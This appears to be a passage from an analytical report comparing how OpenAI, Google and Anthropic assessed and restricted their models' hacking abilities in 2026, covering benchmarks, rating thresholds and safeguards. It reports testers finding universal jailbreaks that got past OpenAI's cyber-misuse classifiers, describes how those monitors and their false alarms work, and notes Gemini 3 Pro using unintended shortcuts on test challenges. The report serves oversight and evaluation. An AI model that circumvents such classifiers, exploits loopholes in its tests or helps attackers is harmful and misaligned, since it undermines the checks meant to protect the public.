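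OpenAI's public statements were less consistent. Fortune (2026) quoted chief executive Sam Altman describing GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that hits 'high'", but the company's post said that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* supports the more cautious statement. It describes High as "a conservative deployment posture" and reports that the model performed strongly on single tasks but did not complete any CyScenarioBench scenario.

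An outsider would struggle to check the canary thresholds. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, yet that model scored 87% on CVE-Bench, the test for consistency. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which came a month after GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 86% on the same test and passed every threshold. OpenAI may have used other evidence of inconsistency, or the scores may have shifted between runs, but a reader can't tell from the published scores why the ratings differ.

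The High rating led OpenAI to add safeguards. One classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model sorted them by risk, from ordinary security questions, through "high-risk dual use" such as searching hardened systems for flaws, to plainly harmful actions such as stealing passwords. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the system sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. Logged-in users could use the model's advanced abilities by default, but people who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber, which opened the same day.

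Testers repeatedly got past the second model. In 1,375 hours of work, hired experts found six complete universal jailbreaks, each of which defeated the blocking on all six sample requests. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex anyway, arguing that jailbreaks were hard to find and that its account monitoring could still catch people who used them.

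### GPT-5.4 Thinking and the missing predecessor

GPT-5.4 Thinking, released on 5 March, was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with the safeguards for High cyber ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares it mainly with GPT-5.2 Thinking because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking, although OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex a month earlier.

The choice of predecessor changes whether GPT-5.4 Thinking appears better or worse at hacking. On the Cyber Range, it scored 26 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking but 7 points lower than GPT-5.3-Codex.

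OpenAI also reported no result for GPT-5.2 Thinking on 4 of the 15 scenarios. Its 47% score equals 7 passes out of 15, so the calculation treats those four as failures. On the 11 scenarios with results for both models, GPT-5.2 Thinking passed 7 (64%) and GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 10 (91%). The gap between the models is about the same size on these 11, but the older model looks considerably more capable than it does with a score of 47%.

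The right baseline depends on the purpose. Someone switching between general-purpose models would naturally compare GPT-5.4 Thinking with GPT-5.2 Thinking. To find out whether a release gives attackers something new, the company should compare it with the strongest model attackers can already use, in any product line. In March, OpenAI's was GPT-5.3-Codex. Even against that model, the results varied by test. On CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.4 Thinking solved five scenarios, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none.

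OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 Thinking High because it passed the same canary thresholds as GPT-5.3-Codex and scored close to it. OpenAI listed GPT-5.3-Codex's scores beside the others, so the missing predecessor did not distort this rating. OpenAI again said it could not be certain that the model had High abilities.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 High but rated GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model released 12 days later, below High, although their scores were close. The mini model scored 81% on capture-the-flag tasks and 83% on CVE-Bench, compared with 88% and 86% for the full model. The CVE-Bench gap is again three attempts out of 102. OpenAI published no Cyber Range result for the mini model.

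OpenAI also stopped sending users with suspicious cyber activity to a weaker model. Instead, it began blocking individual messages from customers whose data it does not retain, unless they had joined Trusted Access. For other users, whose past activity it could review, OpenAI relied on monitoring and action against accounts. These changes disrupted innocent users less, because one risky message no longer moved the rest of their work to a weaker model.

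### GPT-5.5: stronger evidence for the same rating

By April, OpenAI reported, GPT-5.5 had saturated the capture-the-flag tasks. It also passed 14 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios. These tests could no longer measure how far a model exceeded the High threshold, so OpenAI added a harder one called VulnLMP. In this test, GPT-5.5 spent days searching for flaws in real, widely used software, including browsers, pursuing many lines of investigation in parallel. A crash counted only as a lead until a separate checking system confirmed that it had security consequences.

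GPT-5.5 found credible memory flaws in well-defended software and turned some of them into building blocks for an exploit, but it never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI thought the model searched widely enough but chose the wrong leads to pursue and struggled to turn crashes into something an attacker could control. The company treated the results as important evidence that GPT-5.5 had High ability, and as evidence that it had not reached Critical. This evidence is stronger than the basis for the February rating because it includes direct work on real targets. OpenAI also treated GPT-5.6, released in August, as High.

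Outside testers mostly found that GPT-5.5 had improved, but they differed on how much. In Irregular's tests, the average success rate on CyScenarioBench rose from 9% for GPT-5.4 to 26% for GPT-5.5, and the cost of each success fell by a factor of 2.7. Irregular concluded that GPT-5.5 might remove some of the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, which is close to OpenAI's definition of High. Experts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with the model by hand and saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex.

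GPT-5.5 scored 67% on the AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks at the first attempt, up from 52% for GPT-5.4, but the margins of error were 16 and 19 points, so the difference could be chance. The improvement was clearer on the Institute's 32-step corporate network attack. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in 1 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had never completed it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports a later Institute figure of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, compared with 3 of 10 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

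OpenAI responded by blocking two more kinds of help for people outside Trusted Access: large-scale automated searches for flaws, and exploits that chain several flaws together. At the same time, it expanded the programme for verified defenders. The AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the Institute could not check whether the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration error.

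### Precaution and its cost to defenders

Rating GPT-5.3-Codex High on doubtful evidence is defensible because a rating that is too high inconveniences legitimate users but lets OpenAI loosen the controls later, while one that is too low may help someone carry out an attack that nobody can undo. Later events also support the decision. When OpenAI had much better evidence of High ability in GPT-5.5, less than three months after the first High rating, it already had monitoring and an access programme in place.

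OpenAI's experience in biology shows that such a rating can be wrong. In 2025, it treated GPT-5 as High for biological risk without definitive evidence, mainly to prepare for later models. A randomised trial then tested whether AI models, including GPT-5 in the trial's later stages, helped novices do laboratory work. On the main outcome, 5.2% of participants with AI completed the procedure, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. In March 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 had not reached High, but it kept the rating for its later, more capable models.

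OpenAI was also less cautious about its own use of GPT-5.3-Codex than about its customers' use. Its Preparedness Framework called for safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber ability. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI called that wording ambiguous and said it had meant the rule only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. It admitted that it had no robust tests for such autonomy but held that the model had not shown it. OpenAI had placed controls on customers because it was unsure about the model's hacking ability, but its uncertainty about the model's autonomy did not lead it to apply the full controls internally. It monitored internal use only after the fact, which it acknowledged was inadequate for preventing harm.

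How much these safeguards hinder security professionals depends largely on false alarms. On a difficult set of examples, only 37.1% of the user prompts and 24.1% of the model responses that OpenAI's second monitor flagged were actually high-risk or harmful. Ordinary traffic has fewer borderline cases but also far fewer dangerous ones, so the share of false alarms there could be lower or higher. False alarms also weaken security, because reviewers have to search through them to find the real attackers.

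OpenAI expected its controls on GPT-5.3-Codex to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but they could still burden defenders heavily. If security work made up 1% of requests, for example, the monitor could divert a fifth of that work to a less capable model while affecting only 0.2% of all traffic.

The burden grew with GPT-5.5 because defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and needs fixing. Advisers from OpenAI's Cyber Frontier Risk Council recommended keeping many kinds of authorised research open to everyone when people work on their own systems, open-source code or laboratory set-ups and produce defensive results, such as a reproduced crash or a tested patch. They thought some more advanced defensive work might be too sensitive for general access and should be limited to verified users.

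On balance, the February rating was justified. The evidence was thin, but most logged-in users kept the model's full abilities, so the precaution caused fairly little disruption. The wider blocks in April hindered defenders more, but by then OpenAI had stronger evidence of danger. OpenAI would need to publish how often its monitors interrupt legitimate security work in ordinary use, and how long verified defenders wait for access, to show that the disruption stayed reasonable.

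## Google's Gemini models: an alert threshold below the danger level

Google's framework has a middle position, while OpenAI's has no rating between "below High" and "High". A Gemini model can cross the alert threshold, Google's early warning, and still count as below the Critical Capability Level. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, its variant Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and Gemini 3 Pro all crossed the alert threshold for hacking. Each time, Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

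### How Google turns real attacks into challenges

Google bases its tests on what a cyberattack costs the attacker. Its researchers studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, data theft, state espionage and self-spreading worms. They split each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal. For each attack, one or two experts estimated the cost of each phase and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. Google DeepMind (2025) described the resulting framework as the most comprehensive of its kind.

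The costs matter because some phases are bottlenecks. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, including $400,000 to write an exploit and $20,000 to gather information about the target. A model that halves the cost of the exploit saves the attacker 20% of the total, while one that halves the cost of gathering information saves only 1%, even if it does very well on a reconnaissance test.

Google picked four key skills from these attacks: reconnaissance, building hacking tools, using existing tools, and operational security, which means staying hidden during and after an operation. It then worked with an outside partner on 50 capture-the-flag challenges that test these skills. Each challenge covers a single bottleneck, such as developing an exploit for a known flaw, and 12 are rated hard. Google calls this collection v1 of its "key skills" benchmark.

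The model works in a harness that prompts it to plan and revise its plans. It can run system commands and Python scripts and search the web. Google gives it between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts it as solved if at least one attempt captures the flag. Google's cybersecurity experts then review the results and decide whether the model has reached the critical level.

This scoring rule is generous, because a model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 tries and a 98% chance in 200. That makes the score suitable as an early warning, but much weaker evidence of how much money the model would save an attacker, who would have to pay for the failed attempts and sort them from the successes. Google also varies the number of attempts with the model and the difficulty of the challenge, so one model could score higher than another partly because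 it had more tries.

### Results from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.1

By November 2025 Google expected v1 to become too easy, and it had worked with the same partner on a harder set, v2. The 13 challenges in v2 simulate whole attacks. A model might have to scout a network, exploit a flaw, map the machines behind it and then exploit another flaw. The challenges also cover all seven typical attack patterns in Google's framework, which v1 did not.

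| Model | Test version | Challenges solved | Alert threshold | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 models | v1, hard challenges | 6 of 12 | Reached by 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Deep Think | Not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | v1, hard challenges | 11 of 12 | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | v2, whole attacks | 0 of 13 (preliminary) | Reached, on v1 | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No details in model card | No count in model card | Reached | Not reached |

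On v1, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the 2.5 models. In two of the 11, it used a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts and judged that the shortcuts made the tasks only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved both without them. Google counted both solutions as a precaution. Excluding them would give 9 of 12, still clearly above 6, although with only 12 challenges, each one is worth about 8 percentage points.

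Google reported no v2 results for the Gemini 2.5 models, so Gemini 3 Pro is the only model with a published score on both versions. If Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro only on v2, the published scores would have fallen from 6 of 12 to 0 of 13, and a reader could have mistaken a large improvement for a sharp decline.

Running the older models on v2 would probably have added little, since a model that fails half of the single-skill challenges is unlikely to complete a whole attack. But counting only completed attacks gives a model that gets through three of four stages the same zero as one that fails at the start. If Google had published the number of stages each model completed, v2 could have shown whether Gemini 3 Pro got further than its predecessors.

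Google had already retired the other hacking tests from its earlier model cards because they added "little signal" beyond the key skills benchmark. That is a fair reason to stop running them, but their removal leaves v1 as the only basis for comparing Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 3 in the later report.

### What Google did after each alert

After the alerts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Google looked more closely and confirmed that neither model had reached the critical level. The Gemini 3 Pro report states this conclusion without repeating the evidence.

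Gemini 3 Pro's v1 score was over the alert threshold, and Google relied mainly on the v2 result to show that the model was still below the critical level. Outside testers examined an earlier version, which Google judged to be materially as capable as the final one. They found that it was faster than people at some well-defined work, such as basic reverse engineering, but had more trouble with hard tasks. Google released Gemini 3 Pro and kept its existing safeguards against cyber misuse as a precaution.

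Google did not name the outside testers. One complaint on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog about AI was that readers could not verify that the testers were reputable, and that known institutions could at least have confirmed the basic facts at release.

Google made the same decision for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the model card, as quoted by the governance tracker ConductAtlas, the model is above the alert threshold, "as with Gemini 3 Pro", but below the critical level, and remains subject to safeguards.

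The v2 result is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out a serious attack alone. It may not show that the model is below the critical level, because that level concerns the help a model gives to attackers, who can do part of the work themselves. Google itself expects "full or partial automation" of the key skills to make sophisticated attacks cheaper. A criminal group could use the model to write an exploit, which v1 suggests it can sometimes do, and carry out the rest of the attack itself. That would lower the group's costs even if the model failed every v2 challenge.

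To close this gap, Google would need to show how large the saving is. Its cost estimates for past attacks were designed for this purpose, and its experts used them to interpret the scores, but the report's cybersecurity chapter does not estimate how much Gemini 3 Pro would reduce the cost of any attack. It also does not give the number of solved challenges that triggers the alert, or the v2 score that would mean the model had reached the critical level. Without these figures, readers cannot follow how the experts reached their judgement.

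If Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model accordingly and applies safeguards as though it had. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for a similar reason. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but later analysis persuaded it that the model had not. It was confident enough to say that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical level for hacking.

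### How much warning the margin gives

The main benefit of the alert threshold is that it gave Google time. Google had safeguards against cyber misuse running while its models were, by its own assessment, still below the level that would require them. It could also respond to Gemini 3 Pro's jump on v1 without declaring the model dangerous or dismissing the result. Because the alert came from relatively simple tasks, Google had a reason to look at whole attacks before any Gemini model could complete one.

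Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold, so the fact that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached it did not show how much closer they had come to the critical level. By then the useful measurement was the remaining distance to that level, and Google depended on v2 to measure it.

A single generation of progress may also be enough to cover the distance. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 hard challenges on v1, up from its predecessors' six. If a later model made a similar jump on v2, it could go from completing no attacks to completing several between one full assessment and the next. Google reduces this danger by running automated benchmarks on candidate versions during development, and it assesses risk again when an updated model shows meaningful new abilities or a material gain. How well this works depends on whether general benchmarks detect changes in hacking ability. An alert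 threshold on v2, set below the score that would indicate the critical level, would give a more direct warning.

Google can change its thresholds as well as its tests. In September 2025 it revised its framework to put more weight on the harm a model would probably cause in the real world and less on its abilities in isolation. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold for biological and chemical weapons before the revision. Gemini 3 Pro, assessed after it, did not, even though it did significantly better than Deep Think on a benchmark of laboratory biology. Anyone who followed only the alerts would have concluded that the danger had fallen. The revision may well have been an improvement all the same, since knowing laboratory facts is far from enough to make a weapon.

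The conclusion about hacking was the same before and after the criteria changed, which makes that series of results easier to trust. Google could still have strengthened the comparison by applying the new criteria to the Gemini 2.5 results and publishing both outcomes together.

The alert has also been less binding than a formal release condition. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, says that earlier versions tied safeguard requirements mainly to the critical levels. In that sense, Google's safeguards after the alerts were precautions. Version 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels", which trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards earlier. The commentary calls this change good practice that other companies should consider.

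### Less detail on Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google's reporting has been uneven across releases. It published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model came out, and Kahn and Nolan quoted an AI governance expert who called the report "meager" and "worrisome" in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) described Google's plan at the time, which was to publish one detailed technical report per model family and update shorter model cards between reports.

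The Gemini 3 Pro report was a clear improvement because it explained how Google built the challenges, gave separate results for v1 and v2, and disclosed the shortcuts. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google went back to a summary. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had run the framework's tests but published no details.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's card doesn't report how many of the v1 and v2 hacking challenges the model solved. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it solved the last hard challenge on v1 or, more importantly, completed its first whole attack on v2. Either result would be compatible with the published verdict of "alert threshold reached, critical level not reached". The omission also leaves a gap in the series of results just as v2 was starting to matter. A short card is reasonable for a modest update, but it could have included these two numbers.

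### Gemini 4 Argon: defenders first

Google announced its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". Its first users, a select group of trusted defenders in Google's Fairwind Program, received it without guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Google said the model had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use around the world.

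This order of release gives defenders a chance to find and fix flaws before a wider public has the same tool. It resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing more than Google's earlier practice of releasing a model with general safeguards. When the model blocks nothing, safety depends instead on whom Google admits, how well those users protect their accounts, and whether Google notices misuse.

Google set out its approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) on 13 October, nearly two weeks after the news of the defenders' access. Google should ideally publish such an account before anyone outside the company receives an unrestricted model, though the delay is less serious when only a small, vetted group has access than it would be for a general release.

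Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far longer than the summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its cybersecurity assessment runs to seven pages, compared with fewer than three for Gemini 3 Pro, and has separate sections on outside testing and on elicitation (getting a model to show its full ability). Other sections discuss how much cyber misuse the safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google said only that it believed the safeguards would "substantially reduce the risk".

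The Argon report also applies the new tracked levels to biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and to loss of control over AI systems. Its cybersecurity chapter has a section on the critical level but none on a tracked level. Hacking is the area in which Gemini models have been over the alert threshold since 2025, so the case for a formal intermediate level, with safeguards that Google must apply once a model reaches it, is at least as strong for hacking as for the other areas.

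## Claude Mythos Preview: a large jump in exploit writing and a restricted release

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview almost six months before Google took a similar approach by giving Gemini 4 Argon to selected defenders. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview and announced that it would not release the model to the public. This was the first time Anthropic had published a card for a model without making it generally available. The card mainly compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, previously Anthropic's most capable model. The gap between them varies widely by test. They score the same on one benchmark, but Mythos Preview scores about ninety times higher on one measure of exploit writing.

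### Cybench and CyberGym

Cybench is a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four hacking competitions. Anthropic ran 35 of them, and Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts. Opus 4.6 also had a perfect score, with 30 attempts per task, according to *Section 3*, a set of online notes that transcribes the card's charts. Anthropic had corrected grading errors that marked some successful answers as wrong, so older models' scores may differ from those in earlier cards. With both models at 100%, Cybench can't show which is the better hacker, and Anthropic concluded that it is no longer informative enough about the strongest models.

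CyberGym is closer to real security work. It contains 1,507 known flaws in open-source programs. The model receives a general description of a flaw and must produce an input that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the same input does not crash the patched version, which suggests the model hit the right flaw. With one attempt per flaw, Mythos Preview scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6 and 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model.

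Anthropic later raised Opus 4.6's score to 74%, which cuts the gap from 16 points to 9. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports the revised score in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), its review of the public evidence. The group found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and suspected that the highest achievable score was below 95%. The best models can crash over 95% of the programs if any crash counts, so some of Mythos Preview's failures may be crashes caused by a flaw other than the one described.

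### The design of the Firefox 147 test

CyberGym ends with a crash, so it doesn't show whether a model can turn the crash into an attack. The Firefox 147 test, on which Anthropic later compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, starts at that point. It grew out of work with Mozilla, the browser's maker. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox 147, and when Anthropic asked it to exploit them, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. After Mozilla fixed the flaws, Anthropic made the exercise a standard test and has kept using it for later models, including Mythos 5.1.

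The set-up was the same as in the later Opus 5 test, with 250 trials, five from each of 50 crash categories, run on Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's outer defences. The harness imitates the process in which Firefox runs a web page, but omits the process sandbox, which in a real browser would confine an attacker who had taken over that process.

The prompt gives the model one category to start with, but the model can examine the others and choose among them. It has to work out which crashes would let an attacker corrupt memory in a useful way, then turn one into an exploit.

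A full exploit scores 1.0 and a controlled crash scores 0.5. In a controlled crash, the model controls what goes into the processor's registers, the small storage locations the processor works from.

### How 84% and 181 exploits describe the same result

Anthropic published the outcome in two forms. In the card's chart, as transcribed in *Firefox 147* from the same online notes, Mythos Preview succeeded in 84.0% of trials and Opus 4.6 in 15.2%. But Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical post from the same day, reported 181 working exploits against 2. The percentages include partial successes, and the two accounts agree once they are converted into counts:

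| Model | Full exploits | Controlled crash only | Any success | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0 | about 11 | 4.4% | about 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 (0.8%) | 36 | 15.2% | 8.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 181 (72.4%) | 29 | 84.0% | 78.2% |

Carlini and colleagues took the figure of 2 successes from the "several hundred attempts" of the earlier exercise, while the chart's 0.8% implies 2 successes in 250 trials. Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded, whether it got the same count in two separate sets of runs or both figures describe the same runs.

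Mythos Preview achieved some level of success 5.5 times as often as Opus 4.6 and produced full exploits about 90 times as often. Full exploits are closer to what an attacker needs, but the second ratio is unreliable because Opus 4.6 produced only two. A third would have reduced the ratio to 60. The difference in full-exploit rates, about 72 percentage points, is a safer summary.

Almost all of the 181 exploits relied on the same two bugs, whichever category the model had started from. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without the crashes from those bugs, and Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models. Overall, it could use four bugs to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. Mythos Preview's main advance on this test was in reliability, and the evidence that it can exploit a wide range of flaws is weaker.

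Sonnet 4.6 did better when Anthropic removed the two best bugs. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet had recognised those bugs as promising but could not turn them into anything useful. Without them, it explored further and found bugs it could use. Its low score on the standard test therefore partly reflects a poor choice of bugs.

### Searching real software

Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on hacking benchmarks, so Anthropic gave more weight to tests on real programs. It regularly tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that checks software by feeding it random inputs. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and Anthropic grades the worst crash the model causes on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over what the program does next.

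Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused roughly twice as many in the two lowest tiers (595) and reached tier 5, full control, on ten fully patched programs. Neither earlier model reached tier 5.

To look for unknown flaws, Anthropic put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important. In a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely and produced several dozen other findings. The thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total.

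A flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, allows a more direct comparison with the predecessor, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview found the 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing server and wrote an exploit that gives an attacker complete control, with no human help after the initial request. An outside security company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. The target was easier than most because two common defences against this kind of attack did not apply.

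Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could reach over a network, but it produced no working remote exploit in several thousand scans. It did write exploits that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it, sometimes by combining up to four flaws.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published hashes, digital fingerprints that will later prove it already had the reports, though not that the reports are correct. Professional reviewers hired by Anthropic provided a better check. They reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

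A model tested on known flaws may be remembering a published exploit. Carlini and colleagues saw the model refer to published walkthroughs in a few Linux cases. A later Anthropic test, covered in Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), reduced this problem by using Firefox and Windows flaws disclosed after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Mythos Preview could produce working exploits in hours instead of weeks.

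### Why Anthropic limited the model to defenders

Exploit writing was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model. Cheng and colleagues wrote that they were most concerned about its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and join these into a complete attack. It could also give this ability to people who lacked it. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

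Carlini and colleagues expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated bug-finding tools had. But they feared attackers might gain the advantage in the short run if AI companies released the models carelessly. A restricted release would let defenders fix important software before similar models became widespread. In May, Anthropic expected models of this level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

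Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Cisco and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Under the terms, partners could use the model only for cybersecurity work.

Anthropic put few technical limits on what partners could do. Its classifiers sorted activity into three groups: prohibited uses such as building computer worms, high-risk work with some legitimate purposes such as writing exploits, and common work such as looking for flaws. The classifiers monitored all three groups without blocking any, because partners needed these abilities to test their own systems. To prevent misuse, Anthropic therefore relied on choosing partners carefully and noticing if something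 went wrong. For general releases of models with strong hacking abilities, it planned to block the prohibited uses and most of the high-risk work, and to try out the new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first.

Anthropic states in a footnote to its card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had concluded that catastrophic risk from the dangers the policy covers remained low. The policy has no formal threshold for hacking, so it neither required the restriction nor set conditions for lifting it. Anthropic's own judgement led it to be cautious in this case, but the policy would also have allowed it to release the model to everyone.

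In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Giving defenders a head start is less useful if it ends before they can finish the repairs. In October, Anthropic moved the project's members into the most specialised tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which also covers newer models.

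### The UK institute's tests and the newer snapshot

Some critics called the restrictions overblown or a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Outside evidence matters because Anthropic chose the tests and stood to gain from a dramatic result.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on its own expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model succeeded 73% of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The Institute then ran the model on its two cyber ranges with up to 100 million tokens.

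In The Last Ones, the corporate network range, the model must steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps fall into nine milestones and include exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving between machines. The model alternates between reasoning and acting in a simple harness, and it has the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing. The Institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours for the task.

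Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Three successes against none is suggestive but not conclusive. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded three times between them, there would be about a 10% chance that all three successes came from a particular one of them. Average progress is more informative. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

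The model failed the other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office-computing part, so the result does not measure how well it could attack industrial equipment. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The Institute therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

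In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview:

| Cyber range | Early snapshot | Newer snapshot | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | none | 3 of 10 | none |

Glasswing partners were using the newer snapshot, so the Institute's first results, published after the announcement, described a weaker model than the one Anthropic had already given them. METR also tested an early version, in March, and estimated that it could complete half of the software tasks that take people at least 16 hours, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*.

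Early access makes this hard to avoid, because testers need time before a release and the company may keep training the model while they work. The Institute concluded that a later version of the same model can meaningfully change an estimate of what AI can do. A company can reduce the problem by stating which snapshot each tester had and repeating at least the most important outside tests on the released version.

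### Why GPT-5.5 looked equal

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 more widely in April, and the Institute's first comparison suggested that it could hack as well as Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released to the public, scored 48.6%. At that time, GPT-5.5 had completed one fewer run of The Last Ones than Mythos Preview. Axios concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. Sceptics could also argue that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, since the release of GPT-5.5 had not caused a disaster.

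One of the two reasons Epoch AI gives for the apparent tie is that some comparisons used the early snapshot of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The people who called the models equal were right about that snapshot, but partners had a stronger version.

Many of the tests were also nearly saturated, and two models that solve nearly everything will score alike even if one is much stronger. The Institute's collection of shorter hacking tasks has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once the Institute removed the limit.

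Harder benchmarks that came out after the release showed a larger gap. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and, unlike the Firefox test, leaves the engine's own sandbox in place. Mythos Preview used 21 of the flaws to run its own code, and no other model did this with any of them in the same harness. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times using the intended flaw, compared with 15 times for Opus 4.6.

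Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index. The released version of Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The two intervals overlap slightly.

The index is good evidence that Mythos Preview was stronger, but the size of its lead is uncertain, and some of the evidence is less independent than it looks. Anthropic itself ran Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, although ExploitBench's designers checked the results on their benchmark. SCONE-bench, which also contributes to the lead, came from Anthropic and its collaborators. In it, models try to steal simulated money from smart contracts, which are programs that hold funds on a blockchain. Epoch AI describes SCONE-bench as a set of 405 contracts and lists a score of 100% for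 Mythos Preview, but that score appears to come from an updated version with only 12. If the other models were scored on the larger set, part of the gap on this benchmark is due to the different test.

### A less certain jump in finding flaws

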